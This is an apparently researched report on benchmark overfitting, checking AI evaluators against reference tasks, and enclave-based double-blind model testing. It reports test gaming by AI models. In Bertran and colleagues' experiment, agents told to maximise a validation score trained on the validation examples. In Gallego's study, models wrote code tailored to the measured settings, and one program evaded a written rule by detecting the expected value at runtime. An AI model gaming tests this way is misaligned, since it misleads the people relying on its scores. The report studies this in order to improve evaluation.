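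This is good news for anyone who wants to rank models, but less reassuring for a keeper who relies on the score itself, perhaps because a safety rule applies to every model that passes 75% of the tasks. ResNet-152 scored above that threshold on the old images and eight points below it on the new ones, even though a careful team had tried hard to make the two sets equivalent.

### 120 Kaggle competitions

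Kaggle's contests avoid the matching problem because Kaggle usually splits one pool of test items at random into a public part, used for the running scores, and a private part, used for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compares scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

The most detailed analysis covered 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy. In nearly all of them, submissions that did better on the public part did correspondingly better on the private part. Among the top tenth of submissions, which contestants had presumably tuned the hardest, some contests showed signs of overfitting, typically of a percentage point or less. In many contests, statistical tests found more large gaps between public and private scores than chance would produce, so there was probably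 some overfitting, but too little to change the conclusions.

One of these contests, in recognising spoken words, is a particularly hard test of the theory because it drew 24,263 submissions for only 3,171 public items, or nearly eight per item. If a single attacker had made all the submissions and every item had been a yes/no question, the majority-vote attack would have recovered about 98% of the answers. In fact, the top tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private items than on the public ones.

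Five of the 34 competitions had much larger gaps. One was not split truly at random, and another took its roughly 4,000 items from the brain recordings of only seven people. The other three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues excluded all five as outliers, which makes sense in a study of ordinary competitions, but a keeper with 200 tasks resembles the outliers more than the rest. They tentatively advise using at least 10,000 test items.

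Contestants can overfit the public part if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson with close to 2,000 participants. The team leading on the public part had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and fell to eighth when Kaggle revealed the private results. The team lost seven places, but eighth out of nearly 2,000 is still very good. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that contestants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. However, many of its examples are the competitions with the largest gaps on the site, so they don't show how often overfitting happens.

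### Why so little overfitting?

One reason is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%.

A developer is less likely to get a high score by luck when the models it tests are similar. Suppose the 20 variants from the earlier example, each with a true pass rate of 40%, agree on 85% of the tasks. The best of them should then score about 43.6% on the 200 tasks, compared with around 46% if they were independent.

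By the usual calculation, a developer can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and get every score within one percentage point of its true value with 95% confidence, provided the models are fixed in advance. Mania and colleagues show that similarity between models raises this number about fourfold. When each score can influence the next model, they prove a comparable benefit only under the extra condition that, roughly, a small set of models can represent everything the developer might submit.

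ImageNet's 1,000 possible labels also make each score less useful to an attacker than it would be on a yes/no test. Feldman and colleagues found that an attacker can weaken this protection by using an existing model to narrow down the likely labels, but that overfitting remains harder than with yes/no questions.

Researchers' habits probably help too. Blum and Hardt suggested that people react only to clear improvements, and Mania and colleagues mention related work by Zrnic and Hardt on developers who make little use of old results. These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine several of them.

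### AI agents and short recipes

Another explanation is that the winning method is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network, a training algorithm and a batch size. Even if a researcher has looked at hundreds of scores, such a list can hold little information about particular test items. Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on AI agents, which are convenient subjects because a fresh copy remembers nothing about an earlier run.

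The experiment used three copies of Claude Opus. The first, the explorer, trained models on one of eight datasets and had them scored on a hidden validation set, for up to several hundred rounds. Whenever it got a new best score, a second copy read the log and condensed the winning method into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A third copy, the reproducer, received only that prompt and the training data, and tried to build an equally good model.

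With 32-token prompts, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the prompt had left out too much detail. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, yet 16 tokens were enough to reproduce its result. An eight-token prompt left out the batch size and other details, and performance fell sharply. With an empty prompt, the reproducer got only as far as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts contained useful information.

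On all eight datasets, the explorer's scores on the validation set stayed close to its scores on a separate holdout that it never saw. This was also true when the explorer learned only whether each model had set a record. In those runs, the two scores differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification datasets.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They let explorers read the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several datasets they also shrank the validation set, or added wrong labels that a model could predict only by memorising them. At 38 of 102 records, the validation result was now more than 10% better than the holdout result, often because the explorer had trained on the validation examples. Reproducers given 128-token prompts describing the explorers' methods matched the explorer in none of these 38 cases,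 but in 58 of the other 64.

The figure of 38 in 102 therefore shows what can happen when tasks leak to a developer who is determined to use them. Agents that saw only scores hardly overfit at all in these experiments, so the figure is not an estimate of overfitting from scores alone. Because Bertran and colleagues changed both the agents' access and their instructions, the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that could read the validation examples would have exploited them unprompted.

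### Programs that recognise the test

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found AI models tailoring their work to a test without being told to. Gallego had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write fast programs for a graphics chip. The 22 tasks included ten from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised its program, and an automatic harness checked the results and measured the speed on a handful of settings, such as different grid sizes. The harness kept the new version only if it scored better. Gallego then tested the best version on a setting that the search had never used.

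The searches produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. For 16 of them (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the new setting.

| What went wrong | Programs | Example: speed relative to the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| Fast code for the measured settings, slower code for the rest | 9 | 8.14 times on the measured settings, 0.90 times on the new one |
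| Wrong results outside the measured settings | 2 | 36.5 times, then wrong answers |
| A method that suited only the measured sizes or data | 3 | 6.87 times, then 1.02 times |
| No room for improvement on the new setting | 2 | 1.26 times, then 1.00 times |

The last two programs were already running the chip close to its limit on the new setting, so no program could have been much faster there. Without them, the share that failed through some kind of overfitting is 14 of 53, or 26%.

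Many of the programs contained an explicit test, such as "if the grid is 256 wide, use this code". One of the worst had no such test, but Opus 4.7 had rewritten a shared subroutine in a way that doubled the speed on the measured settings and cut it to a third on the new one. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the mode it had slowed down, so this was probably neglect rather than a plan to cheat.

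Hiding the final setting removed one kind of gaming. Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the final setting, and in four cases a model wrote special code for it and then passed the final test. These four cases count as successes, so the 30% is an underestimate. When Gallego deleted the disclosures and ran the searches again, the special code disappeared in all four cases. The overall pass rate stayed about the same, but on one task the speed of GPT-5.5's program on the final setting fell from 2.31 times the starting speed to 0.68 times.

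Secrecy didn't help if the model could guess the setting. One model wrote special code for a standard cryptographic size that nobody had mentioned. Gallego got more reliable tests from grid sizes that were not powers of two, and from changes in the statistical pattern of the data, which a program can't easily recognise. A written rule against building the settings into the code failed because the winning program obeyed its wording by reading the value while it ran, and switched to special code if the value was the expected one.

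Gallego used one type of chip and ran a single search for each model and task, so the 30% is rough. Even if the 53 wins were independent, the 95% range would be about 20% to 44%. The models also knew which settings the harness measured and received detailed results for each, so their position was similar to that of a developer who has the keeper's tasks in its logs.

The number of test items probably explains much of the difference from Bertran and colleagues' ordinary runs. When a test has only three settings, a program that recognises them can win on all three, but recognising three of 5,000 validation examples barely improves a model's score.

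### Chatbot Arena

Companies that sell AI models have stronger reasons to pick a flattering score than most academic researchers do. On Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing models, visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The site combines the votes into a score for each model. A 100-point lead means voters are expected to prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time.

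Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies had tested many private variants there and published only the scores they liked. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. (Several of the authors worked at Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard. They say so in the paper.)

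Singh and colleagues measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A simulation they ran gave bigger effects, but the paper is inconsistent about the size. It reports a gain of roughly 100 points from ten variants in one passage and roughly 50 points from 20 variants in another.

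LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores were consistent. It also denies that the policy was secret or favoured anyone, saying that the rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity. In LMArena's own simulation, picking the best of 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each gained only about 11 points, and the gain faded as new votes came in.

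A companion note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the original simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. If a company tests ten variants and releases the one that people actually prefer, the leaderboard has worked as intended.

Both sides are right about the role of luck. The 17-point difference between the identical copies was probably noise, because their margins of error overlap, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still gains from noise. With the Cohere experiment's margins of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical variants would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's figure of 11 points is consistent with the same calculation with more votes per score. Neither figure is close to 100, but either could move a model up several places.

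LMArena's strongest point is that new votes correct for luck. When a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. A keeper with 200 fixed tasks can't correct for luck this way, because a rerun uses the same tasks that happened to suit the winner.

Singh and colleagues also found that developers could learn what Arena voters like. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real site. Still, the result resembles the earlier case of a developer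 who orders a thousand practice spreadsheets. In both cases, the score rises because the model has practised the right kind of task, and fresh questions of the same kind would not reveal this.

### Does secrecy delay saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that it does. To measure saturation they compare the best score on a benchmark, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. If the benchmark has n items, they calculate

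R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if its index is 0.7 or more, as it is for 29 of their 60.

The formula divides by √n instead of the usual n. Akhtar and colleagues did this to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it means a set of 200 tasks is treated as if it had 14. If the best model passes 40% of the 200 tasks, the set is labelled saturated unless the fifth-best model is at least about 11 points behind. With the usual formula, a gap of 3 points would be enough to avoid the label. When they tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five bands. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily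 on the choice of formula.

Benchmark age and size predicted saturation best. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend in the saturation index with age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a larger test set a lower index for the same scores.

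The comparison between public and private benchmarks is much weaker evidence, because only 4 of the 60 were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated regardless of secrecy, there is a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four private ones would be. So even if none of them had been saturated, the difference would not have been statistically significant on a simple count.

Saturation also doesn't show whether tasks have leaked. A benchmark can saturate without any leak, and faulty grading can also bunch scores together, as it did on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A leak can even lower the index. If one developer obtains the tasks and its model jumps 20 points ahead of the others, the top five scores spread out and the benchmark looks less saturated.

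Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone, which is still sound advice simply because models improve. They list ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was scoring 93.8% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2.

### From 10,000 images to 200 tasks

The reassuring results come from cheap tests with many items, and luck matters much more with fewer items. If a developer tests 2,000 independent systems, each with a true accuracy of 40%, on 20,000 items, the best score should be about 1.2 points too high. In the earlier example, with only 20 systems and 200 tasks, the best score was about 6.5 points too high. Expensive tasks limit the number of submissions, but not nearly enough to make up for the smaller test set.

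The protective methods also get weaker as the sample shrinks. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on small samples. Short recipes offer little formal protection either. For a recipe that fits in 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the description-length bound gives a margin of about 20 points with 5,000 examples and 98 points with 200.

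Some of the explanations for mild overfitting should carry over better. Successive models from one developer probably fail many of the same tasks, as the ImageNet models did, and few agent tasks have a simple yes/no answer to reveal.

But Kaggle contestants and ImageNet researchers had large training sets drawn from the same source as the test, so they could make real progress without relying much on test scores. Developers of AI agents often lack such a training set. A developer with only a few practice tasks for a rare skill, such as finding flaws in industrial control software, may watch each score on the hidden set much more closely. That would probably make overfitting more common, although nobody seems to have measured this effect.

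The ARC puzzles come closest to a real case. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize's organisers acknowledged that by 2024 about 10,000 scores had been reported on the same 100 private tasks, and that this created a risk of overfitting. That is 100 scores per task, compared with nearly eight per item in the speech contest. If the scores had come from 10,000 independent systems, each with a true pass rate of 40%, the best would have reached about 59% by luck. Real entries resemble one another and many are much weaker than the leaders, so the actual inflation was surely smaller, but measuring it would require fresh tasks of the same difficulty.

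## Can evaluators overfit the calibration tasks too?

An evaluator who knows that the reference model should score 40% can keep changing the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts or the grading script until it does. This needn't be dishonest, because most people look for faults while a result seems wrong and stop once it seems right. Suppose an evaluator tries ten variants of a faulty set-up, each equally likely to score anywhere between 30% and 50%. The chance that at least one lands within two points of 40% is 89%, even if none removes the fault. This is a form of selection bias in which the evaluator selects the expected score instead of the highest one.

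### Two evaluators who both report 40%

Suppose the reference model always passes the same 80 of the 200 tasks. Evaluator A runs it correctly and reports exactly those 80. Evaluator B sets the time limit too short, which cuts the model off on 30 of those 80, so B's first result is 50 tasks, or 25%. B expects 40%, decides that the grading script must be too strict, and loosens it until it accepts 30 wrong answers and the total reaches 80.

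| | Passes among the 80 tasks the model can do | Passes among the other 120 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 80 | 0 | 40% |
| Evaluator B | 50 | 30 | 40% |

B agrees with the reference results on 140 of the 200 tasks. Two unrelated lists of 80 passes would agree on about 104.

B's two mistakes cancel only for a model that passes 40%. If the time limit always loses 30 in 80 correct solutions and the script always accepts a quarter of the wrong ones, a model with a true pass rate of p gets a score of

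0.625p + 0.25(1 − p)

A model that really passes 80% of the tasks would score 55%, and one that passes 10% would score about 29%. If the tasks measure a dangerous ability, B would report the stronger model as far less dangerous than it is.

Adjusting the set-up on half the tasks and checking it on the other half wouldn't have caught B, because B's mistakes would cancel on the second half too. A second reference model would work better. If the mistakes affect both models at the same rates, B can match two different reference values only by making no mistakes. But the keeper would have to establish another reference value, and each check would take twice as many runs.

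### Proficiency testing

Laboratories have dealt with this problem for decades through proficiency testing. A provider sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and compares each result with the value it has assigned to that material. About 36,000 clinical laboratories in the United States had to take part as of January 2020, according to their regulator, CMS (2022). *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* likens such tests to calibration checks on an instrument, because a failure rules out any claim to accuracy but a pass doesn't guarantee accurate work in the field.

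The international standard for the organisations that run these tests is ISO/IEC 17043, published as ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2023). It requires a provider to plan how it will prevent participants from colluding or falsifying results, and what it will do if it suspects either. The provider also needs a policy that stops participants from gaining an advantage through early disclosure of the assigned values, and normally has to tell them to treat the samples like routine ones.

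The standard's confidentiality rules mainly protect the participants. The provider must keep their identities secret unless the participants agree otherwise. The report after each round usually includes the assigned values. A provider that reuses samples in another round must first confirm their values.

A keeper who lends the same 200 tasks to one evaluator after another is running what ISO calls a sequential scheme, in which laboratories test the same item in turn, sometimes over years. According to the standard, this gives participants more opportunity to collude. They also need feedback while the scheme is running, so the provider can't withhold all of it until the end.

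The American rules are more detailed about laboratories' conduct. Section 493.801 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the usual staff to test the samples by the usual methods, alongside their regular patient work, and as many times as they would test a patient's sample. The person who does the test and the laboratory's director must both attest to this. Laboratories, including separate branches of the same laboratory, may not discuss their results with one another before the reporting deadline. A laboratory that intentionally sends its sample to another for analysis can lose its certification for at least a year.

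The rule about the number of tests targets what *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* calls the averaging problem. Some laboratories analyse a proficiency sample several times and report the average, although they analyse ordinary samples only once. An AI evaluator could easily do the same. In the earlier example, where repeat runs of the reference model vary by 2.2 points, the average of five runs would vary by only about 1 point, so the evaluator would look more precise than it is when it runs a customer's model once.

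The ban on comparing notes matters for a similar reason. If five competent evaluators share their results, a sixth can work out the reference value to within about a point without running anything.

### Announced and disguised samples

Even with such rules, a laboratory that knows it is being tested may take more care. Evaluators can measure this effect by disguising some samples as ordinary work. In an influential early study, *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone arranged for disguised urine samples to be sent to 13 laboratories. Error rates on samples that contained cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that laboratories usually got 90% to 95% of announced samples right. The two figures come from different groups of laboratories, though, and only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had signed up for announced tests.

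Parsons, Reilly and colleagues made a much better comparison in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001). They sent the same blood samples to the same certified laboratories both openly and disguised as patients' samples. The laboratories got unacceptable results on 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. Of the 22 laboratories in the first phase, 13 performed significantly differently on the two kinds of sample. Seven would have passed on the announced samples but failed on the disguised ones.

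Parsons and colleagues concluded that most of the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to change whether a laboratory passed overall. That may be right for most of the laboratories, but seven of 22 is still a lot to pass by mistake.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found a similar gap for lead in household dust and paint. In EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001), 12 customers of accredited laboratories slipped test samples into their ordinary shipments over three rounds. The laboratories had all passed an announced test of the same materials, but about 11% of their results on the disguised samples fell outside that test's limits. The average results stayed close to the target values, but the standard deviation of the dust results was more than twice as large as in the announced test, even after EPA removed the extreme values.

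This evidence is weaker than the blood study's. These laboratories produced only 31 results when the test was announced, compared with 257 when it was disguised, and the failures came from a few laboratories. Some of the extreme values were reporting errors, but the laboratories had sent these errors to customers, who would have acted on them. An announced test that prompted staff to double-check the paperwork would therefore have hidden a real problem.

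The Houston Forensic Science Center routinely tests its analysts with disguised samples. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how its quality staff invent cases, with fake names and addresses, and submit them as if they came from the police. By 2018 the staff aimed to submit enough of these to equal 5% of each section's completed cases. By the end of that year, analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests.

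Examiners spotted tests through small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, and one examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Two analysts working near each other noticed they had almost identical drug samples. The laboratory gave a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who spotted a test, and used their explanations to disguise later tests better. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like this needs at least two full-time staff.

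The perfect record is hard to compare with the lead studies because the laboratory sent no matching set of announced samples. Some of its standards were also lenient. For example, a fingerprint case counted as satisfactory even if no prints appeared, as long as the analyst had used the right technique.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI evaluators, so the size of the effect in AI is unknown. It could be larger than in a blood laboratory, since an evaluator usually has more freedom to choose its method and can easily rerun a task.

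### Joint testing of AI models

AI evaluators have begun to test the same models together. By July 2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had held three joint testing exercises. In the third, institutes from several countries tested AI agents on public tasks that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in the scores.

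In ISO's terms, this is closer to a collaborative trial, which tests a method, than to a proficiency test, which tests the people using it. Testing the method first seems right, since ISO notes that proficiency testing requires valid methods and suitable test items, which new fields may not have yet. But an exercise on public tasks, where everyone discusses methods openly, can't show whether an evaluator would have got the right answer alone.

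### What a keeper can do, and what it costs

The easiest protection is still to withhold the reference value until the evaluator has committed to a score. In *Extensive Evaluation of a Method for Quantitative Measurement of Aflatoxins*, a study of a test for mould toxins in animal urine, the organisers didn't tell the laboratories the concentrations, how many different concentrations there were, or how many samples had each one. If the keeper had withheld the 40% reference value, evaluator B would have submitted 25% and been caught. However, an evaluator who may resubmit until the keeper accepts the score can still reach 40% by tuning, though more slowly. The keeper therefore has to count attempts, and staff have to help evaluators who can't find their own mistakes.

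Comparing results task by task catches B even at 40%, but the keeper has to allow for tasks on which the model's own results vary. In the earlier example, the model has an even chance on 80 of the tasks, and the other 120 are stable. A correct run should match the reference on all 120 stable tasks, while B would match on about 85. If the keeper checked ten stable tasks, chosen at random after B had submitted its results, the check would find at least one mismatch about 97% of the time.

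The keeper needs repeated runs to learn which tasks are stable. A task with an even chance of success gives the same result ten times in a row only about once in 500 tries, so ten runs can sort nearly all tasks into stable and unstable. These runs would cost $10,000 at $5 per task, but the keeper will already have paid for many of them to establish the 40%. The keeper must not tell the evaluator which tasks failed to match, or the evaluator can fix those tasks one by one.

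Giving each evaluator a different subset of tasks makes it harder for them to copy one another. Laboratory medicine commonly uses a milder version of this. In *Multicenter External Quality Assessment Program for PCR Detection of Mycobacterium ulcerans*, the organisers sent coded samples to national laboratories and changed the order of the codes from one panel to the next. Changing the order would do little for AI tasks, because evaluators can recognise a task by reading it. But if the keeper gives four evaluators 50 tasks each, with no overlap, each subset has its own reference value and each evaluator can leak only a quarter of the tasks.

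If a 50-task subset has the same mix of stable and unstable tasks as the full 200, the standard error of a repeat run rises from 2.2 points to about 4.5. The evaluator can get back to 2.2 points by running the 50 tasks four times, which takes no more task runs than running all 200 once. But a small subset can also miss rare faults, however many times the evaluator runs it. If a bug affects only four of the 200 tasks, a random 50 has about a 31% chance of including none of them.

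Disguising the whole check as ordinary work would give the most realistic result. The keeper could pose as a customer who wants a new model tested, submit the frozen reference model under a false name, and present the calibration tasks as the customer's own. At Houston's rate of 5%, an evaluator that does 20 jobs a year would get one disguised check a year. The evaluator might still recognise the old model from its answers, and would certainly recognise tasks it had seen before, so each evaluator would need tasks new to it.

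Disguising the calibration tasks also makes them harder to keep secret. An evaluator that thinks the tasks are ordinary will give them only ordinary protection. It might store them on a shared drive, quote one in a report, or try them on another company's model. A contract could forbid all this, but unusually strict terms might reveal that the job is a check on the evaluator.

A keeper can avoid this conflict by checking some of the evaluator's real work instead. South Korea's programme for monitoring drug-resistant infections does this, according to *Performance of a quality control center supporting national antimicrobial resistance surveillance*. In most months, a central laboratory retests about 5% of each participating laboratory's samples, chosen at random from those already tested, and compares the results one by one. For an evaluator that has run 1,000 tasks, the keeper would rerun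 and regrade 50, which would cost about $250 plus staff time. This would expose none of the calibration tasks. But the keeper would need access to the customer's model, and with no reference value, it would have to examine the transcripts to tell which of two conflicting results was right.

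## Can a model be tested without its developer seeing the tasks?

Testing a commercial model on secret tasks usually leads to a deadlock, because one side must hand over something it wants to protect. The evaluator can send its tasks to the developer's servers, where copies may remain despite a promise of zero data retention. Or the developer can give the evaluator the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Weights are very expensive to produce, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

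In practice, the evaluator nearly always accepts that the developer can see the tasks. According to *Double Blind Evals*, no outside evaluator is known to have received a leading model's weights just to protect a benchmark. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

An open-weight model can be tested without its developer seeing the tasks, because the evaluator can download the model and run it on its own machines. A keeper can therefore check evaluators without involving any developer by using an open-weight reference model. Such a check would miss faults in how an evaluator uses commercial APIs, though, and this approach doesn't help with testing new commercial models.

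The two sides could instead send the tasks and the weights to a third party that both trust. But that party would then hold both secrets, and a single break-in could expose them.

### How an enclave test works

An enclave is a computer, or part of one, whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops, so even the machine's owner can't read the contents.

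Encryption alone doesn't protect the tasks, because the program inside the enclave could still send them to the developer. The evaluator needs proof of which code is running, called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* describes roughly this procedure:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to make digital signatures. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
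2. As the machine starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The chip signs a list of these hashes. It includes a random number that the evaluator has just sent, which proves that the list is new, and a key for sending encrypted messages to this particular enclave.
4. The evaluator compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It can work these out by building the software from its public source code, or rely on somebody who has done so.
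5. If every hash matches, the evaluator encrypts the tasks and sends them.

The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains why this works. If the approved code never releases the tasks, releasing them would take different code, which would have a different hash.

The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights. Both sides also have to approve the code, which is awkward when the developer's code for running the model is a trade secret. *Double Blind Evals* solves this by letting each side black out parts of its code. An automatic checker confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can reach the network. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading the hidden parts.

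Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the model on the tasks and sends the results to whoever the parties chose in advance. These could range from a single pass or fail to the full text of every reply. Full replies should go only to the evaluator, since a reply containing a repaired spreadsheet program reveals a good deal about task 117. Developers also have reason to restrict what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for tests that examine a model's internal workings, to limit how much an evaluator could extract about the model.

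Medical AI has a similar deadlock, because hospitals can't hand out patients' records. Mitchell reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026) that developers can now have their models tested on such records inside Google's enclaves, without the developers seeing the records or the hospitals seeing the models.

### The 2024 trial and the 2026 pilot

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first trial, which used no secret models or tasks. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tasks. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files,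 running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that.

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that was already a year old. OpenMined's software managed the approvals, and two organisations each ran a separate evaluation:

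- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit auditor, used prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. They came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
- The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to their own prompts. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. The pilot therefore gives the public evidence about the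 method but not about Gemini's safety.

The enclave probably slowed the model very little. *Double Blind Evals* puts the extra computing at less than 5%, but this figure comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, not from the pilot. NVIDIA also reports minimal slowdown on its newer chips. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, which matters to a keeper who wants to test models from a dozen developers. A second test with the same developer and the same code should be much easier.

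The pilot also fell short of the full design. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source operations would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could neither inspect nor check against the agreed list. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't rebuild it exactly because each build uses a private signing key. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

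Google owned the cloud computers as well. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire, but here the cloud company was the party that wasn't supposed to see the prompts. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. The arrangement was still a large improvement on an ordinary API test, because it made it very unlikely that the prompts would be copied into a log or a training set by accident, and much harder to copy them deliberately. A later test could reduce the remaining trust by using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did with Microsoft's.

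### Computing without an enclave

Cryptography can avoid the need to trust a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, each side keeps its data on its own machine, and the machines exchange messages that look random. In the classic example, two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. In a model test, the inputs are the weights and the tasks, and the output is a score.

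*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that supports this cryptographic method, enclaves and the simpler approaches, and compares their speed. Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, took 0.053 seconds per test item on a trusted third party's machine and about 1% longer in an enclave. The cryptographic method took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as on the third party's machine, and the full test of 5,153 items needed 199 terabytes of messages.

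Rajore and colleagues call this overhead tractable, which is fair for short questions like the 100-token items they timed. But an agent working on a long task may process a million tokens. If time and data grew in proportion, one such task would require about 34 hours and 390 terabytes of data, and 200 tasks would take more than nine months. The timings are from 2024 and the methods are improving, but leading models are also far larger than Llama 2 7B.

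The table compares the routes.

| Route | Who else can read the tasks | Who else can read the weights | What the evaluator has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | The developer | Nobody | The developer's promises |
| Evaluator's own machines | Nobody | Anybody, since the weights are public | Its own security |
| Third party | The third party | The third party | The third party |
| Enclave | Nobody, if it works | Nobody, if it works | The chip maker, the cloud company and the approved code |
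| Cryptographic computation | Nobody | Nobody | The mathematics, and usually the developer's willingness to follow the protocol |

### What an enclave leaves open

Scores still reveal information when a model is tested in an enclave. A developer who tests 20 variants this way and sees every score can release the one that scored highest by chance.

Tasks that use tools are harder to keep inside the enclave. The AILuminate prompts needed only a written reply, but task 117 needs a spreadsheet program and somewhere to run code. The evaluator can put both inside the enclave, although each tool adds software that both sides must review. A live web search is a bigger problem, because the model's search terms have to leave the enclave. The evaluator could supply saved web pages instead, but the test would then not measure how well the model searches the real web.

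The hardware may also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025) lists several known kinds of attack on enclaves, including side channels, which reveal information about encrypted data through clues such as timing. Once a flaw is known, attestation lets evaluators refuse to use machines that run the vulnerable version, but it can't protect tasks that an attacker has already read. Some of the chip's lowest-level software is also secret, so users have to trust what the manufacturer says about it.

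Model size is another limit. The pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of these chips. *Double Blind Evals* names clusters of many chips as the next step, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

Attestation of the software also doesn't prove that the developer supplied the weights its customers use. The evaluator could check by sending non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public API and comparing the replies.

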